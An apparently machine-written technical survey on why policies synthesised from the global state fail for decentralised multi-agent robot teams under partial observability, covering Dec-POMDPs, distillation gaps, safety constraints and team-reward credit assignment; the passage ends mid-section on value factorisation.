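# Why centralised policy synthesis falls short for decentralised multi-agent systems under partial observability

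## Centralised policy synthesis and the information it assumes

Centralised policy synthesis computes, in one place and ahead of time, how a whole team of agents should act. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of the environment and a statement of what the team must achieve or avoid, and an algorithm returns a single rule that covers all the agents. The method draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns behaviour from trial, error and a numerical reward, and on formal verification, in which a program checks a model of a system against an exact specification. Verification engineers used to mostly check existing controllers, but Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe a clear shift towards computing the controller from the specification, so that it is correct by construction. Some robots already use this approach; for example, one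 long-term project placed mobile robots in offices and care homes, with control software that repeatedly solves such a model as the map changes.

"Correct" here means correct relative to the model and for agents that have the information the computed rule takes as input. The second condition is easy to overlook for a team of separate robots.

### Markov decision processes and joint actions

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, a robot might work alone on a warehouse floor divided into a 10 by 10 grid. The state is the cell where the robot stands, so there are 100 states. At each step the robot can move north, south, east or west, or wait. Because its wheels can slip, a move east might succeed with probability 0.9 and leave the robot where it was with probability 0.1. These numbers are transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching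 state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each pair of state and action, perhaps +10 for arriving at the packing station and −1 for every step on the way. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case a function from states to actions.

With three robots on the floor, the state has to record all three positions. This global state is a full description of the environment and all agents at one moment. The robots move simultaneously, and their combined moves, such as ⟨east, wait, north⟩, form a joint action. Transition probabilities now depend on the joint action, because whether two robots collide depends on what both do.

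In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) calls this model a multi-agent MDP. It consists of a set of agents I, a set of global states S, a set of actions A_i for each agent i, transition probabilities P, one reward function R for the whole team, and either a number of steps T or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A centralised policy maps each state in S to a joint action in A = A_1 × … × A_n. Mathematically, this is an ordinary MDP in which one decision-maker chooses every agent's action, so any single-agent solver will run on it.

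### From a model to a table

Synthesis starts with a model in which the engineer lists the global states, joint actions and transition probabilities, and labels the states with relevant facts, such as "collision" or "goal".

Synthesis also needs a requirement, which can be a reward to maximise, a bound on a probability, or a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run unfolds over time. Probability bounds and temporal logic are usually combined. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) uses the example of a robot on a small grid with a hazard cell and a goal cell. The formula P≥0.8[F≤10 goal] means that the robot reaches the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8, and Pmax=?[¬hazard U goal] is a query for the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal without entering the hazard first. (F stands for "eventually",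 U for "until", and G for "always".) The same formula can be used for verification, which checks whether every possible policy satisfies it, or for synthesis, which looks for one policy that does.

A solver takes over from there. The commonest in model-checking tools is value iteration. To find the best chance of reaching the goal safely, it gives the goal the value 1 and every other state the value 0, and then sweeps through the states, applying

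V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

while it holds the goal at 1 and the hazard at 0. A robot one cell west of the goal, with the slippery wheels from before, gets the value 0.9 after one sweep and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 after two. The values climb towards the true optimum, and since plain value iteration has to stop somewhere, researchers have developed variants with guaranteed error bounds. Linear programming and policy iteration (which improves a policy step by step until no change helps) solve the same problem.

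The solver outputs a table in which each row pairs a global state with a joint action. For example, when robot 1 is at (3,4), robot 2 at (3,5) and robot 3 at (8,1), the joint action is ⟨wait, east, north⟩. One row per state is enough for reaching a target. A requirement such as "visit shelf A, then shelf B" needs memory, so the solver combines the model with a small automaton that tracks progress through the formula, and the table has a row for each combination of global state and stage of progress.

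These tables grow fast as robots are added. Three robots on the 10 by 10 grid give up to 100³ = 1,000,000 global states and 5³ = 125 joint actions, so the solver must consider up to 125 million state-action pairs. A fourth robot raises the limit to 100 million states and 625 joint actions. For simple requirements, the solving time is polynomial in the size of the model, but that size is exponential in the number of robots.

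### Kinds of safety requirement

"Safe" has at least three meanings in this literature, and what a method guarantees depends on which one it uses. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit on expected cost as its standard case. The designer adds a cost function c(s, a) alongside the reward and requires the expected total cost, E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)], to stay at or below a threshold d. An MDP with such limits is called a constrained MDP. Because the limit applies to the average, individual runs may exceed it.

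One can express a probability bound, Pr(failure) ≤ δ, as an expected-cost constraint by assigning a cost of 1 to entering a failure state that ends the run, and 0 to everything else. This conversion is inexact when the discount factor is below 1. At γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the total, so a policy can satisfy the constraint even when its failure probability exceeds δ.

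The strictest kind is "never", a hard constraint that must hold at every step of every run. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example that collisions are never allowed, written G ¬collision in temporal logic. On a floor where wheels slip, a policy that meets this constraint must keep robots out of any position from which a slip could cause a crash.

Suppose the limit for the warehouse is an average of 0.1 collisions per shift. A policy that causes ten collisions in one shift out of a hundred meets this limit, as does a policy that causes one collision in every tenth shift. Under a rule that at most 5% of shifts may contain a collision, the first policy passes and the second fails. Both policies would violate a rule that collisions must never happen.

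Engineers often enforce hard constraints with a shield, a filter that removes unsafe actions during training and use. The shield is computed from a model of the environment. A central shield filters joint actions based on the global state, while a local shield filters one agent's actions based on that agent's observations.

### Two assumptions behind the output

A robot must know the global state to find the right row of the table. Robot 1 therefore needs to know where robots 2 and 3 are at the moment it moves. Amato points out that if every robot knows the global state, sharing out the policy is trivial, because each robot can carry a copy of the whole table and read off its own entry in the joint action.

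The method's other assumption is that the learner has access to a team reward, a single number that scores the joint result. When the policy is calculated from a known model, the engineer writes down the reward function. In reinforcement learning, someone has to measure the joint outcome at each step and feed it to the algorithm.

*An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) describes a pipeline that relies on both assumptions. The test problem is guarded flag collection, in which three agents move through a building of halls and rooms, pick up six flags and head for a goal area while cameras watch some of the passages. The camera between Hall A and Room A detects an agent with probability 0.18 in direct view, 0.12 in partial view and 0.06 when the agent stays hidden. An agent's run ends when a camera detects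 it. The problem has about 15,000 states with one agent and about 820 million with three.

That is too large to check directly, so the pipeline first builds an abstract model. It merges states that carry the same labels and replaces single moves with options, which are actions that last several steps. El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that the abstract and full models satisfy the same formulas in a fragment of probabilistic computation tree logic, a temporal logic with probability bounds. As expected for an abstraction that merges steps, the fragment leaves out "at the next step" and "within n steps".

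The requirements were specific to each agent. They included that cameras catch agent 1 with probability below 0.15 and agents 2 and 3 with probability below 0.3 each, and that all three agents reach the goal with probability at least 0.8. Storm, a model checker, checked 1,000 generated abstract joint policies against these requirements. One passed, with agent 2's risk at 0.297, just under its limit. Because this method is generate-and-test rather than optimisation, better policies may well exist among those never generated.

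The agents then learned their detailed moves by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action. During training, a shield blocked any move that departed from the chosen abstract policy, and the agent stayed in place and received a reward of −1. Over five runs, in tests without the shield, cameras never caught agent 1 but caught agent 2 in about 12% of episodes and agent 3 in about 5%. The whole team reached the goal in about 84%. The capture rates are well below Storm's figures, presumably because the safety check had assumed direct view at every camera. Without the shield in training, agents entered a forbidden state in 61% of episodes. Plain deep Q-learning without the abstract policy did even worse on the task, and agent 2 never reached the goal.

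These results are good, but they depend on each agent knowing the global state. Each agent has its own network and learns separately, yet the paper's definitions make its policy a function from S to A_i, which takes the global state as input. The shield also compares the whole team's situation with a joint policy. The safety result therefore applies to agents that always know where their teammates are and which flags remain. El Mqirmi and colleagues used a shared team reward to score the abstract policies, but gave each agent individual rewards in training because this made learning easier.

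### Models with hidden states

The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops the assumption that the decision-maker sees the state. It keeps the single decision-maker, the states S, actions A, transition probabilities P and reward R. It adds a set of possible observations Ω and a function O, where O(o | a, s′) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The full model is the tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O⟩ with a starting distribution b_0 over states and a horizon or discount factor.

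A POMDP policy maps histories of observations and actions to actions, because a single observation may not be enough. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show this on their small grid by making two cells look identical to the robot. If the robot always makes the same move whenever it gets that ambiguous observation, its probability of reaching the goal safely is zero. A robot with memory can go east twice, which makes it likelier that it stands in the farther of the two cells, and then turn south. (Solvers often condense the history into a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states.)

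In a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, several agents each choose an action at every step using only their own observations so far. The joint action changes the global state, each agent receives a new local observation, and the team receives one shared reward. The model is written as ⟨I, S, {A_i}, P, R, {Ω_i}, O, T, γ⟩, again with a starting distribution b_0. Here Ω_i is the set of local observations agent i can receive, and O(o_1, …, o_n | a, s′) is the probability that the agents receive o_1 to o_n together after joint action a has led to s′. In the warehouse, robot 1 might observe only its own cell and the four cells around it.

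Agent i's local history h_i is the sequence of its past actions and observations. Its local policy π_i maps each h_i to an action in A_i, and a decentralised policy consists of one local policy per agent. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) define essentially this model in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. They note that it reduces to a POMDP with one agent and prove that it is much harder to solve with two or more.

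The multi-agent POMDP lies between the two, with agents pooling their observations at every step. Amato observes that its formal definition looks the same as the Dec-POMDP's, although the permitted policies differ.

| Model and type of control | What an action may depend on | Form of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent MDP, central control | The global state | S → A |
| Multi-agent POMDP, central control | The histories of all agents | H_1 × … × H_n → A |
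| Dec-POMDP | The agent's own local history | H_i → A_i, for each agent i |

### Central training and central execution

"Centralised" can describe how people obtain a policy or how agents carry it out. With centralised execution, each agent's action may depend on information from all the agents, which in practice requires something like fast, free and perfect communication. With centralised training, the learning algorithm may use global states and other agents' policies, even if the agents won't have access to them during execution. Centralised training doesn't require centralised execution, and Amato reports that combining it with decentralised execution is the most common approach in the field. Bernstein and colleagues likewise study central planning for distributed agents, where one planner works out all the agents' policies in advance and each agent then acts on its own observations.

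Amato also separates the algorithm from the agents. The algorithm needs the reward to compare policies, but the agents' rules never take the reward as input. The team reward is therefore no longer needed once training ends, unless the robots keep learning in service. However, a policy of the form S → A needs the global state at every step while the robots run. A warehouse operator with a complete simulator can train centrally and still be unable to run the resulting table on robots that cannot see past the next shelf.

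## Why a policy computed from the global state cannot simply be divided among agents

If the robots cannot run the central table, they can try to divide it among themselves. Each robot takes its own action from every joint action and learns to reproduce it from its own observations. Researchers call this imitation learning, or distillation, with the central policy as the expert (or teacher) and each robot's local policy as a student. During training, the expert receives the global state from a simulator, while the students receive only their local observations.

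Training robots to copy an expert that sees the global state can fail in three ways. A robot's observation may not determine which action the expert would take. The expert's actions for different robots may depend on one another in a way that robots acting separately cannot reproduce. And because the expert already has the global state, it does not need actions that only gather or pass on information, so the robots never learn them. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses "imitation gap" for both the difference between the expert's policy and the learner's and the loss of reward that results when a learner copies an expert that saw more than the learner can.

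### One observation, two required actions

Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019), in *CESMA*, follow the cutting-up plan closely. They train one expert on the observations of all agents joined together, and then train a separate network for each agent to match its part of the expert's output. The expert is a function π*(o_1, …, o_M) with a component π*_i for agent i, while agent i's student has to be a function of o_i alone. Trouble arises when two joint observations agree in o_i and yet

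π*_i(o_1, …, o_i, …, o_M) ≠ π*_i(o′_1, …, o_i, …, o′_M).

A clash occurs when a policy computed from the global state requires agent i to take different actions in states where it has the same observation. The paper's formal definition compares joint actions, which is too broad because it also includes cases where only a teammate's action changes, in response to something the teammate can see. The proof about communication uses the single-agent version. If agents have memory, the comparison is between local histories instead of single observations, which makes clashes rarer but still possible.

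According to *RAIL* (2026), a single student can copy its teacher exactly if the teacher's action depends only on what the student observes. If the teacher acts differently in two states that the student cannot tell apart, and both states occur, the imitation loss stays above zero however long training lasts.

What does the student learn in such states? Weihs and colleagues prove that it learns an average. When the student matches the expert's action probabilities as well as its observations allow, its policy is

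π_student(o) = E[π_expert(s) | the student observes o].

Suppose a warehouse robot stands at a blind corner, and on 30% of visits a second robot approaches the crossing out of view. The central table has the first robot wait on those visits and go east on the rest. The averaged copy waits with probability 0.3 and goes east with probability 0.7, whether or not the second robot is coming. It therefore drives into an occupied crossing on 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of visits.

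Training minimises how often the copy disagrees with the expert, but among the three rules compared here, those that disagree less are less safe. The averaged copy disagrees on 42% of visits. A copy that always goes east disagrees on only 30%, the lowest possible figure, but it enters the occupied crossing on all of those visits. A robot that always waits disagrees on 70% of visits and never collides at this corner, though it also makes no progress.

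### What the CESMA bound supports

Lin and colleagues give a theorem that relates disagreement to lost reward. It builds on DAgger, an imitation method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Plain copying trains the student only on situations that the expert reaches. After one mistake the student may be somewhere the expert never goes and make further errors, so an error rate of ε per step can lead to a total loss of as much as T²ε over T steps. DAgger lets the student act, records what the expert would have done in the situations the student reached, adds these answers to the training data, retrains the student and repeats.

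For a policy that disagrees with the expert at rate ε in the situations it meets itself, Ross and colleagues prove

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where J is the expected total cost and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Severity enters through u. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. If a wrong action breaks something for good, u can grow with the length of the run.

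Theorem 1 in CESMA assumes that every decentralised policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of at least c_p. It defines ε_N as the lowest average disagreement that any decentralised policy achieves on the situations collected over N rounds of training. With enough rounds, it states, some student π̂ from the sequence satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_N + O(1) ≤ J(π*) + Tc_p + O(1).

The second inequality is in the wrong direction. If every policy disagrees at a rate of at least c_p, then ε_N is also at least c_p, so replacing ε_N with c_p makes the bound smaller without justification. For example, over the 25 steps of the paper's runs, with c_p = 0.1 and ε_N = 0.3, the argument supports a bound of 7.5 on the extra cost, while the theorem states 2.5 (leaving aside the constant in both). The proof in the appendix infers ε_N ≤ c_p directly from "at least c_p". It would be sound if c_p were an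 upper limit on the disagreement rate of the best decentralised policy.

The first inequality also drops u, which is valid only if no disagreement causes a loss greater than 1. Lin and colleagues further conclude that decentralising always incurs a cost of partial observability, but an upper bound can't show that this cost is above zero. A robot can also disagree with the expert without losing anything, for example by taking the other of two equally long, equally empty aisles.

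Their experiments show that the problem can be mild. In a navigation task where several agents had to cover the same number of landmarks, each agent observed the relative positions of all landmarks and teammates, and lacked only the teammates' velocities. The students matched the expert's reward. Training the expert to a given level took about 50,000 episodes and decentralising it took another 7,000, whereas MADDPG, which trains local policies directly with central critics, needed 80,000 to more than 100,000. This is good evidence that copying can be efficient when local observations leave out little, but we can't infer much from it about robots that cannot see past the next shelf.

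### Coordination that does not factor

Copying a central teacher can also fail when nothing is hidden. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example with three agents who must each output an integer so that the total is 10, a target they all know. The central teacher has them act in turn. The first picks 3 or 4 with equal probability, the second always picks 3, and the third sees the first number x and outputs 7 − x. The total is always x + 3 + (7 − x) = 10.

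When three independent students are trained on this teacher, the first learns to output 3 or 4 with equal probability, the second learns to output 3, and the third, which no longer sees x, also learns to output 3 or 4 with equal probability. Their four possible joint outputs are equally likely.

| First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
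| 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

The students succeed half the time, even though each has copied its own part perfectly, because copying the parts separately loses the dependence between the agents' actions. A joint policy factors if the probability of each joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, π(a_1, …, a_n) = π_1(a_1) × … × π_n(a_n). This teacher's policy does not factor. If the first agent chose evenly among k numbers instead of two, the students would succeed only one time in k.

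In this example, the students can avoid the problem by fixing the answer 4, 3, 3 in advance. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) proves that every Dec-POMDP with a finite number of steps has at least one optimal joint policy without any randomness. A similar fix is therefore always possible in principle for a team that only maximises expected reward, and the team never needs the kind of coin flip that makes the students fail. The result doesn't extend to problems with an expected-cost constraint. If the only useful action costs 1 and the limit on average cost is 0.5, the best policy takes that action half the time, and several agents may then have to share the result of one coin flip.

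Even without a constraint, a teacher trained by reinforcement learning or fitted to recorded data may be random, and its randomness causes problems for the students. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) studies this with two agents whose valid joint actions are (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), and distinguishes two sources of error. The first is a poorly trained teacher, which sometimes produces actions between the two valid pairs that the students then copy. Lee and colleagues removed most of this error by tying each region of the teacher's random input to one valid pair. The second is that each student drew its own random number, so the students still produced (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). When both students read one shared random signal, they settled on the valid pairs without exchanging observations or messages.

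A shared signal of this kind could be a common random seed loaded before the robots set off. It solves only the coordination problem, because it carries no information about the environment. Li and colleagues' algorithm, MAGPO, instead keeps the teacher close to what independent students can represent. Safety filters have a related problem, since a set of safe joint actions may not split into separate safe sets for each agent.

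### No reason to look or signal

The remaining failure is that the expert never takes actions that serve only to gather or share information. Lin and colleagues note that their expert has full observability and so has no incentive to communicate with itself. A policy that reads the global state likewise gains nothing from looking around a corner or slowing down to get a better sensor reading, and such actions use time or other resources.

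In a constructed example where the loss is easy to compute, agent 2 must open one of two doors. One is safe and the other is dangerous, each door is equally likely to be the safe one, and agent 2 cannot tell them apart. The team earns +10 if agent 2 opens the safe door and −100 if it opens the dangerous one. Agent 1 will see which door is safe. Before it looks, it can switch on a signal that will show agent 2 whatever agent 1 sees. Switching on the signal reduces the team's reward by 1.

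The central policy reads the safe door from the global state. It leaves the signal off, has agent 2 open that door and earns 10 in every run.

The students copy this. Agent 1 learns to leave the signal off, and its imitation is perfect. Agent 2 has the same observation in every run, while the expert's action is "left" in half of them and "right" in the other half. Whether agent 2 ends up choosing at random or always choosing the same door, it is wrong half the time, and the team earns on average

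½ × 10 + ½ × (−100) = −45.

The best decentralised policy switches the signal on, opens the safe door and earns 10 − 1 = 9. (The order of events matters a little. If agent 1 could look first, it could signal only when the left door is safe, silence would mean "right", and the average would rise to 9.5.)

The bound from Ross and colleagues, uTε, exactly matches the drop from 10 to −45. Opening the wrong door scores u = 110 less than opening the right one, a run has T = 2 steps, and the students disagree with the expert in ε = 1/4 of all steps, so uTε = 55.

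For safety, the probability of opening the dangerous door matters more than the reward. This probability is zero under the central policy, so a model checker would confirm that the policy satisfies the hard constraint "never open the dangerous door". The copy opens that door in half of all runs. The model, the specification and the training contain no errors, but the proof covers only agents that read the global state.

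There is a decentralised policy that never does harm, at a penalty of 1. But nothing in the central calculation favours it, and more copying of the expert won't produce it, because the expert never signals.

For the same reason, the expert never demonstrates caution. Suppose agent 2 may also leave both doors shut for a reward of 0. It should do this when it has no signal, but the expert never does. Weihs and colleagues describe a similar task called Poisoned Doors. One door opens only with a fixed code that the agent must discover, and gives a reward of 1. One of the other doors, chosen at random, gives +2, and the rest give −2. The expert is told where the +2 is and always goes there. With four doors, a student that copies the expert picks at random among the three doors without a code and earns −⅔ on average, whereas it would have earned 1 by working out the code.

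Engineers often add reinforcement learning after imitation to close such gaps. Weihs and colleagues point out that in Poisoned Doors this is worse than never imitating, because the agent must first unlearn the habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance. Their own method uses imitation only in states where the student can predict the expert's action, and reward everywhere else. Lin and colleagues instead train each agent to send messages that reduce the receiving agents' imitation errors, which gives agents a reason to signal that they otherwise lack.

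### How much the agents must lose

Although a central policy may be impossible to execute, its value is still informative. Write V_dec for the best expected team reward under decentralised control, V_pool for the best when all agents pool their observations at every step, and V_state for the best when one controller reads the global state. Then

V_dec ≤ V_pool ≤ V_state.

A controller that pools every agent's observations can run any decentralised policy by computing what each agent would do, so it can do at least as well as the agents acting separately. A controller that reads the global state can run any pooled policy by drawing simulated observations from the observation probabilities O and feeding them to that policy. This gives the same distribution of runs, so the global-state controller can do at least as well as the pooled one.

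The door example separates the two steps. The second row below changes it so that neither agent ever sees which door is safe.

| Who sees the safe door | V_dec | V_pool | V_state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither agent | −45 | −45 | 10 |

In the first case, the whole loss comes from the agents being separated, so letting them communicate freely by radio would remove it. Communication would not help in the second case, because the loss comes from state that none of the agents can observe.

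Oliehoek and colleagues analyse several central value functions that overestimate the reward a decentralised team can obtain. An exact search over decentralised policies needs such an overestimate so that it can discard a partly built policy once even an optimistic estimate of its value falls below that of the best complete policy found so far. The researchers also point out that the agents cannot act on the central calculation, because it requires a joint belief that depends on every agent's actions and observations, and no agent has access to all of these during execution.

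A controller with the global state can do at least as well as any decentralised policy, so if it cannot keep the probability of a collision below 1%, no decentralised policy can. But its success would not show that separate robots, each with only partial observations, can also stay below 1%.

The ordering does not show how large the gaps are. In *Fully Decentralized Policies for Multi-Agent Systems*, Dobbe, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2017) estimate a related quantity, the unavoidable error when an agent reconstructs its central action from local data. In their motivating example, a central optimiser computes the best setting for each controllable device in an electricity grid, and each device must then approximate its setting on its own. They treat this as a compression problem in which each device sees a compressed version of the full state. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information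 theory, gives the minimum error for a given amount of compression.

Let u_i* be the action the central policy assigns to agent i, x_i the agent's local measurement, and û_i the action the agent takes. Since û_i depends on the rest of the system only through x_i, it can share no more information with u_i* than x_i does: I(û_i; u_i*) ≤ I(x_i; u_i*), where I is mutual information. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, mutual information equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so û_i can correlate with u_i* no more strongly than x_i does.

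Now take the squared error. If û_i and u_i* have equal means, standard deviations σ̂ and σ, and correlation r, then

E[(u_i* − û_i)²] = σ² + σ̂² − 2rσσ̂.

The error falls as r rises, so the best choice is the largest value allowed, r = ρ_i, the correlation between u_i* and x_i (taken as positive). Setting the derivative with respect to σ̂ to zero gives σ̂ = ρ_iσ. Substituting both yields σ²(1 − ρ_i²), and summing over the agents gives the bound

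D* = Σ_i σ_i²(1 − ρ_i²).

Suppose three robots receive central speed commands that each have variance 4, and their local measurements correlate with those commands at 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The smallest possible errors are 4 × 0.19 = 0.76, 4 × 0.75 = 3 and 4 × 1 = 4, or 7.76 in total. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the error. The best local rule is the conditional mean E[u_i* | x_i], whose standard deviation is ρ_iσ_i, so the robots vary their speeds with standard deviations of 1.8, 1 and 0, and the third always drives at the average speed regardless of its measurement.

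Dobbe and colleagues state that this distortion measures the distance between actions, and that the loss in the team's objective may be quite different. They add that the best decentralised policy may look nothing like the central one, as with the door signal. A policy with less distortion can also be less safe. For example, a central policy might steer a robot one metre to the left or right of an obstacle straight ahead, choosing each side equally often, depending on which saves a teammate time. A robot that cannot see the teammate minimises its average squared error by steering 0 metres to either side, which gives an error of 1 but takes it into the obstacle. Always passing on the left is safe but has an average squared error of 2.

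### When copying works

Distillation has nevertheless produced good controllers for legged robots and self-driving cars, so the theory should also explain its successes. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that distillation can miss near-optimal policies even in POMDPs whose observations are informative enough for other methods to have guarantees. They also prove that it works with a polynomial amount of data and computation under a condition that, in essence, requires the observed history to reveal the state exactly.

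Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, relax this to histories that nearly reveal the state. If b_h is the belief at step h, the decodability error is

ε_h = E[1 − max_s b_h(s)],

the average probability that the most likely state is the wrong one. A belief of 95% in one state contributes 0.05, and a coin flip between two states contributes 0.5. Song and colleagues consider a student that draws a state from its belief and does what the expert would do there. They prove that the distribution of this student's runs differs from the expert's by at most 2Σ_h ε_h in total variation, the largest difference in probability that any event can have. A student that only approximates its belief adds a further term.

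They use the result to compare rewards, but it also applies to safety, because a collision is an event too. If the expert never collides and the decodability error is 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the student collides in at most 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 20% of runs, which is a weak guarantee even though the sensor is very good. Unless the error is exactly zero, a hard constraint becomes a bound on the probability of violating it. In a team, the agents' errors add up, because the joint action differs from the expert's as soon as one agent's action does.

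How fast the errors accumulate depends on whether the state changes randomly. Song and colleagues analyse a model in which each observation identifies the state except with a small probability δ. If the state moves deterministically, each further observation helps to identify it, and the total loss stays proportional to δ however long the run. If the state moves at random, old observations become less informative about the current state. Song and colleagues construct a case of this kind where the student's runs must differ from the expert's by an amount that grows like δ times the number of steps, even with unlimited memory. Reinforcement learning without an expert can still find the best local policy there, because it does not involve matching actions that depend on the hidden state.

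They tested this on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, which had to move using camera images. They trained an expert on the simulator's full state, then distilled it into students that saw the three latest frames, using either plain copying or DAgger. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning algorithm directly on the images. They repeated each experiment five times.

| Condition | Result |
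|---|---|
| No motor noise | DAgger reached the best performance on all three tasks, and sooner than reinforcement learning; plain copying kept up on the walker but fell behind on the dog and humanoid |
| Random noise added to every motor command | Reinforcement learning's advantage over DAgger generally grew with the noise; more frames sometimes helped it and did not help DAgger |

The pattern matches the theory, but the experiments have limits that matter for teams. Each task has only one decision-maker, so coordination cannot fail. Song and colleagues also leave out tasks that need active information-gathering, which excludes tasks like the door example. They report average reward, which does not show how often the humanoid fell.

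Song and colleagues trained several experts under different amounts of motor noise and distilled each into a student for an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise produced better students than the expert trained at 0.2, clearly for the humanoid and modestly for the dog. This is probably because a noisier environment favours smoother behaviour, with similar actions in similar states, so it matters less when the student confuses two of them. The benefit vanished when the environment itself had no motor noise.

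Other work also shapes the expert to suit the student. Weihs and colleagues found in a small grid world that students did better with teachers whose field of view was closest to their own. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) has the teacher learn from a representation it shares with the student, so that it cannot rely on information the student lacks, such as the location of the goal. These methods give up some of the expert's performance to get behaviour that the student can reproduce. In the warehouse, such an expert would slow down at every blind corner, even when the simulator shows that nobody is coming.

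## Team rewards and shared safety costs

Engineers can train each robot's local policy directly, by trial and error on the team's joint result, instead of training it to copy a central expert. Each robot then learns only what its own observations can support. But it has to learn from a single team reward, without knowing whose action raised or lowered it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

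### What one number hides

Suppose in one step robot 2 delivers a parcel, worth +10, while robot 1 scrapes a shelf, worth −2. Both robots receive the total, +8, so robot 1's learning algorithm treats the scrape as a success. This error averages out over many runs if robot 2 delivers equally often whether or not robot 1 scrapes the shelf. With fifty robots, however, the other forty-nine add so much noise to the reward that robot 1 needs far more data to detect its own 2-point penalty.

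Partial observability makes team rewards harder to learn from. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) point out in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* that agents receive spurious rewards caused by teammates they cannot observe. These teammates are also still learning, so the average result of the same action keeps changing.

In experiments with two agents, a central learner that pooled their observations often produced one active agent and one "lazy" one. For example, suppose a football team's reward is the number of goals it scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the other player's shots lead to worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. A lazy robot can also look safe, since a parked robot rarely causes a collision.

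### Comparing an action with its alternatives

One remedy is to ask what the team would have received if a single agent had acted differently. The difference reward for agent i is

D_i = r(s, a) − r(s, (a_−i, c_i)),

where a_−i stands for the other agents' actions and c_i is a default action. If robot 1's default is to wait, the scrape scores 8 − 10 = −2, and robot 2's parcel drops out. Any change of action by agent i that raises D_i also raises the team reward, because the second term does not depend on what agent i did.

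Somebody has to choose the default, however, and rerun a simulator from the same state for every agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both with a method called COMA. It trains a central critic Q(s, a), a learned estimate of the team's future reward, and replaces the default with an average over the agent's own policy:

A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′_i | h_i) Q(s, (a_−i, a′_i)).

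The sum, taken over all actions a′_i available to agent i, is called the counterfactual baseline. If robot 1 is equally likely to scrape the shelf or wait, the baseline is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Scraping then scores −1 and waiting scores +1. Foerster and colleagues prove that subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected policy update. It helps by reducing noise.

"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit saw only as far as it could shoot. Across four scenarios, COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles. A version with the same central critic but an ordinary baseline won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%.

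These results don't show whether the critic gave individual actions the right credit. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) checked this in a simulator that can replay any moment of a fire with the same random events but one action changed. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) each saw a window of the map and chose among 20 actions. Moghaddasi trained them with four signals and measured how much of the map burned and for how long.

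| Training signal | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Difference reward from replaying one step | 20.9% |
| Local reward for treating cells at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The exact difference reward beat the shared reward in all eight pairs of runs, while the learned credit did not help. Four of the eight policies trained on learned credit had stopped changing because their outputs hit a numerical limit, but removing the limit did not help either.

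Moghaddasi then examined four of the critics. They predicted the team's return well, with R² above 0.9, but the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. A critic is trained only on the results of actions that agents took, but an agent's credit also depends on the critic's estimates for actions the agent did not take. The overestimate alone may not matter, because the learning algorithm rescales credit. The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which is more worrying. These results come from one simulator and one family of critics, but they are good evidence that a critic can predict the team's return accurately and still assign credit inaccurately.

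### Building the team value from local values

Value factorisation gives each agent i a function Q_i(h_i, a_i) that scores the agent's actions from its local history, and combines these scores into a team value during training. The aim is Individual-Global-Max (IGM), the property that when every agent picks its own highest-scoring action, the joint action is the best for the team.

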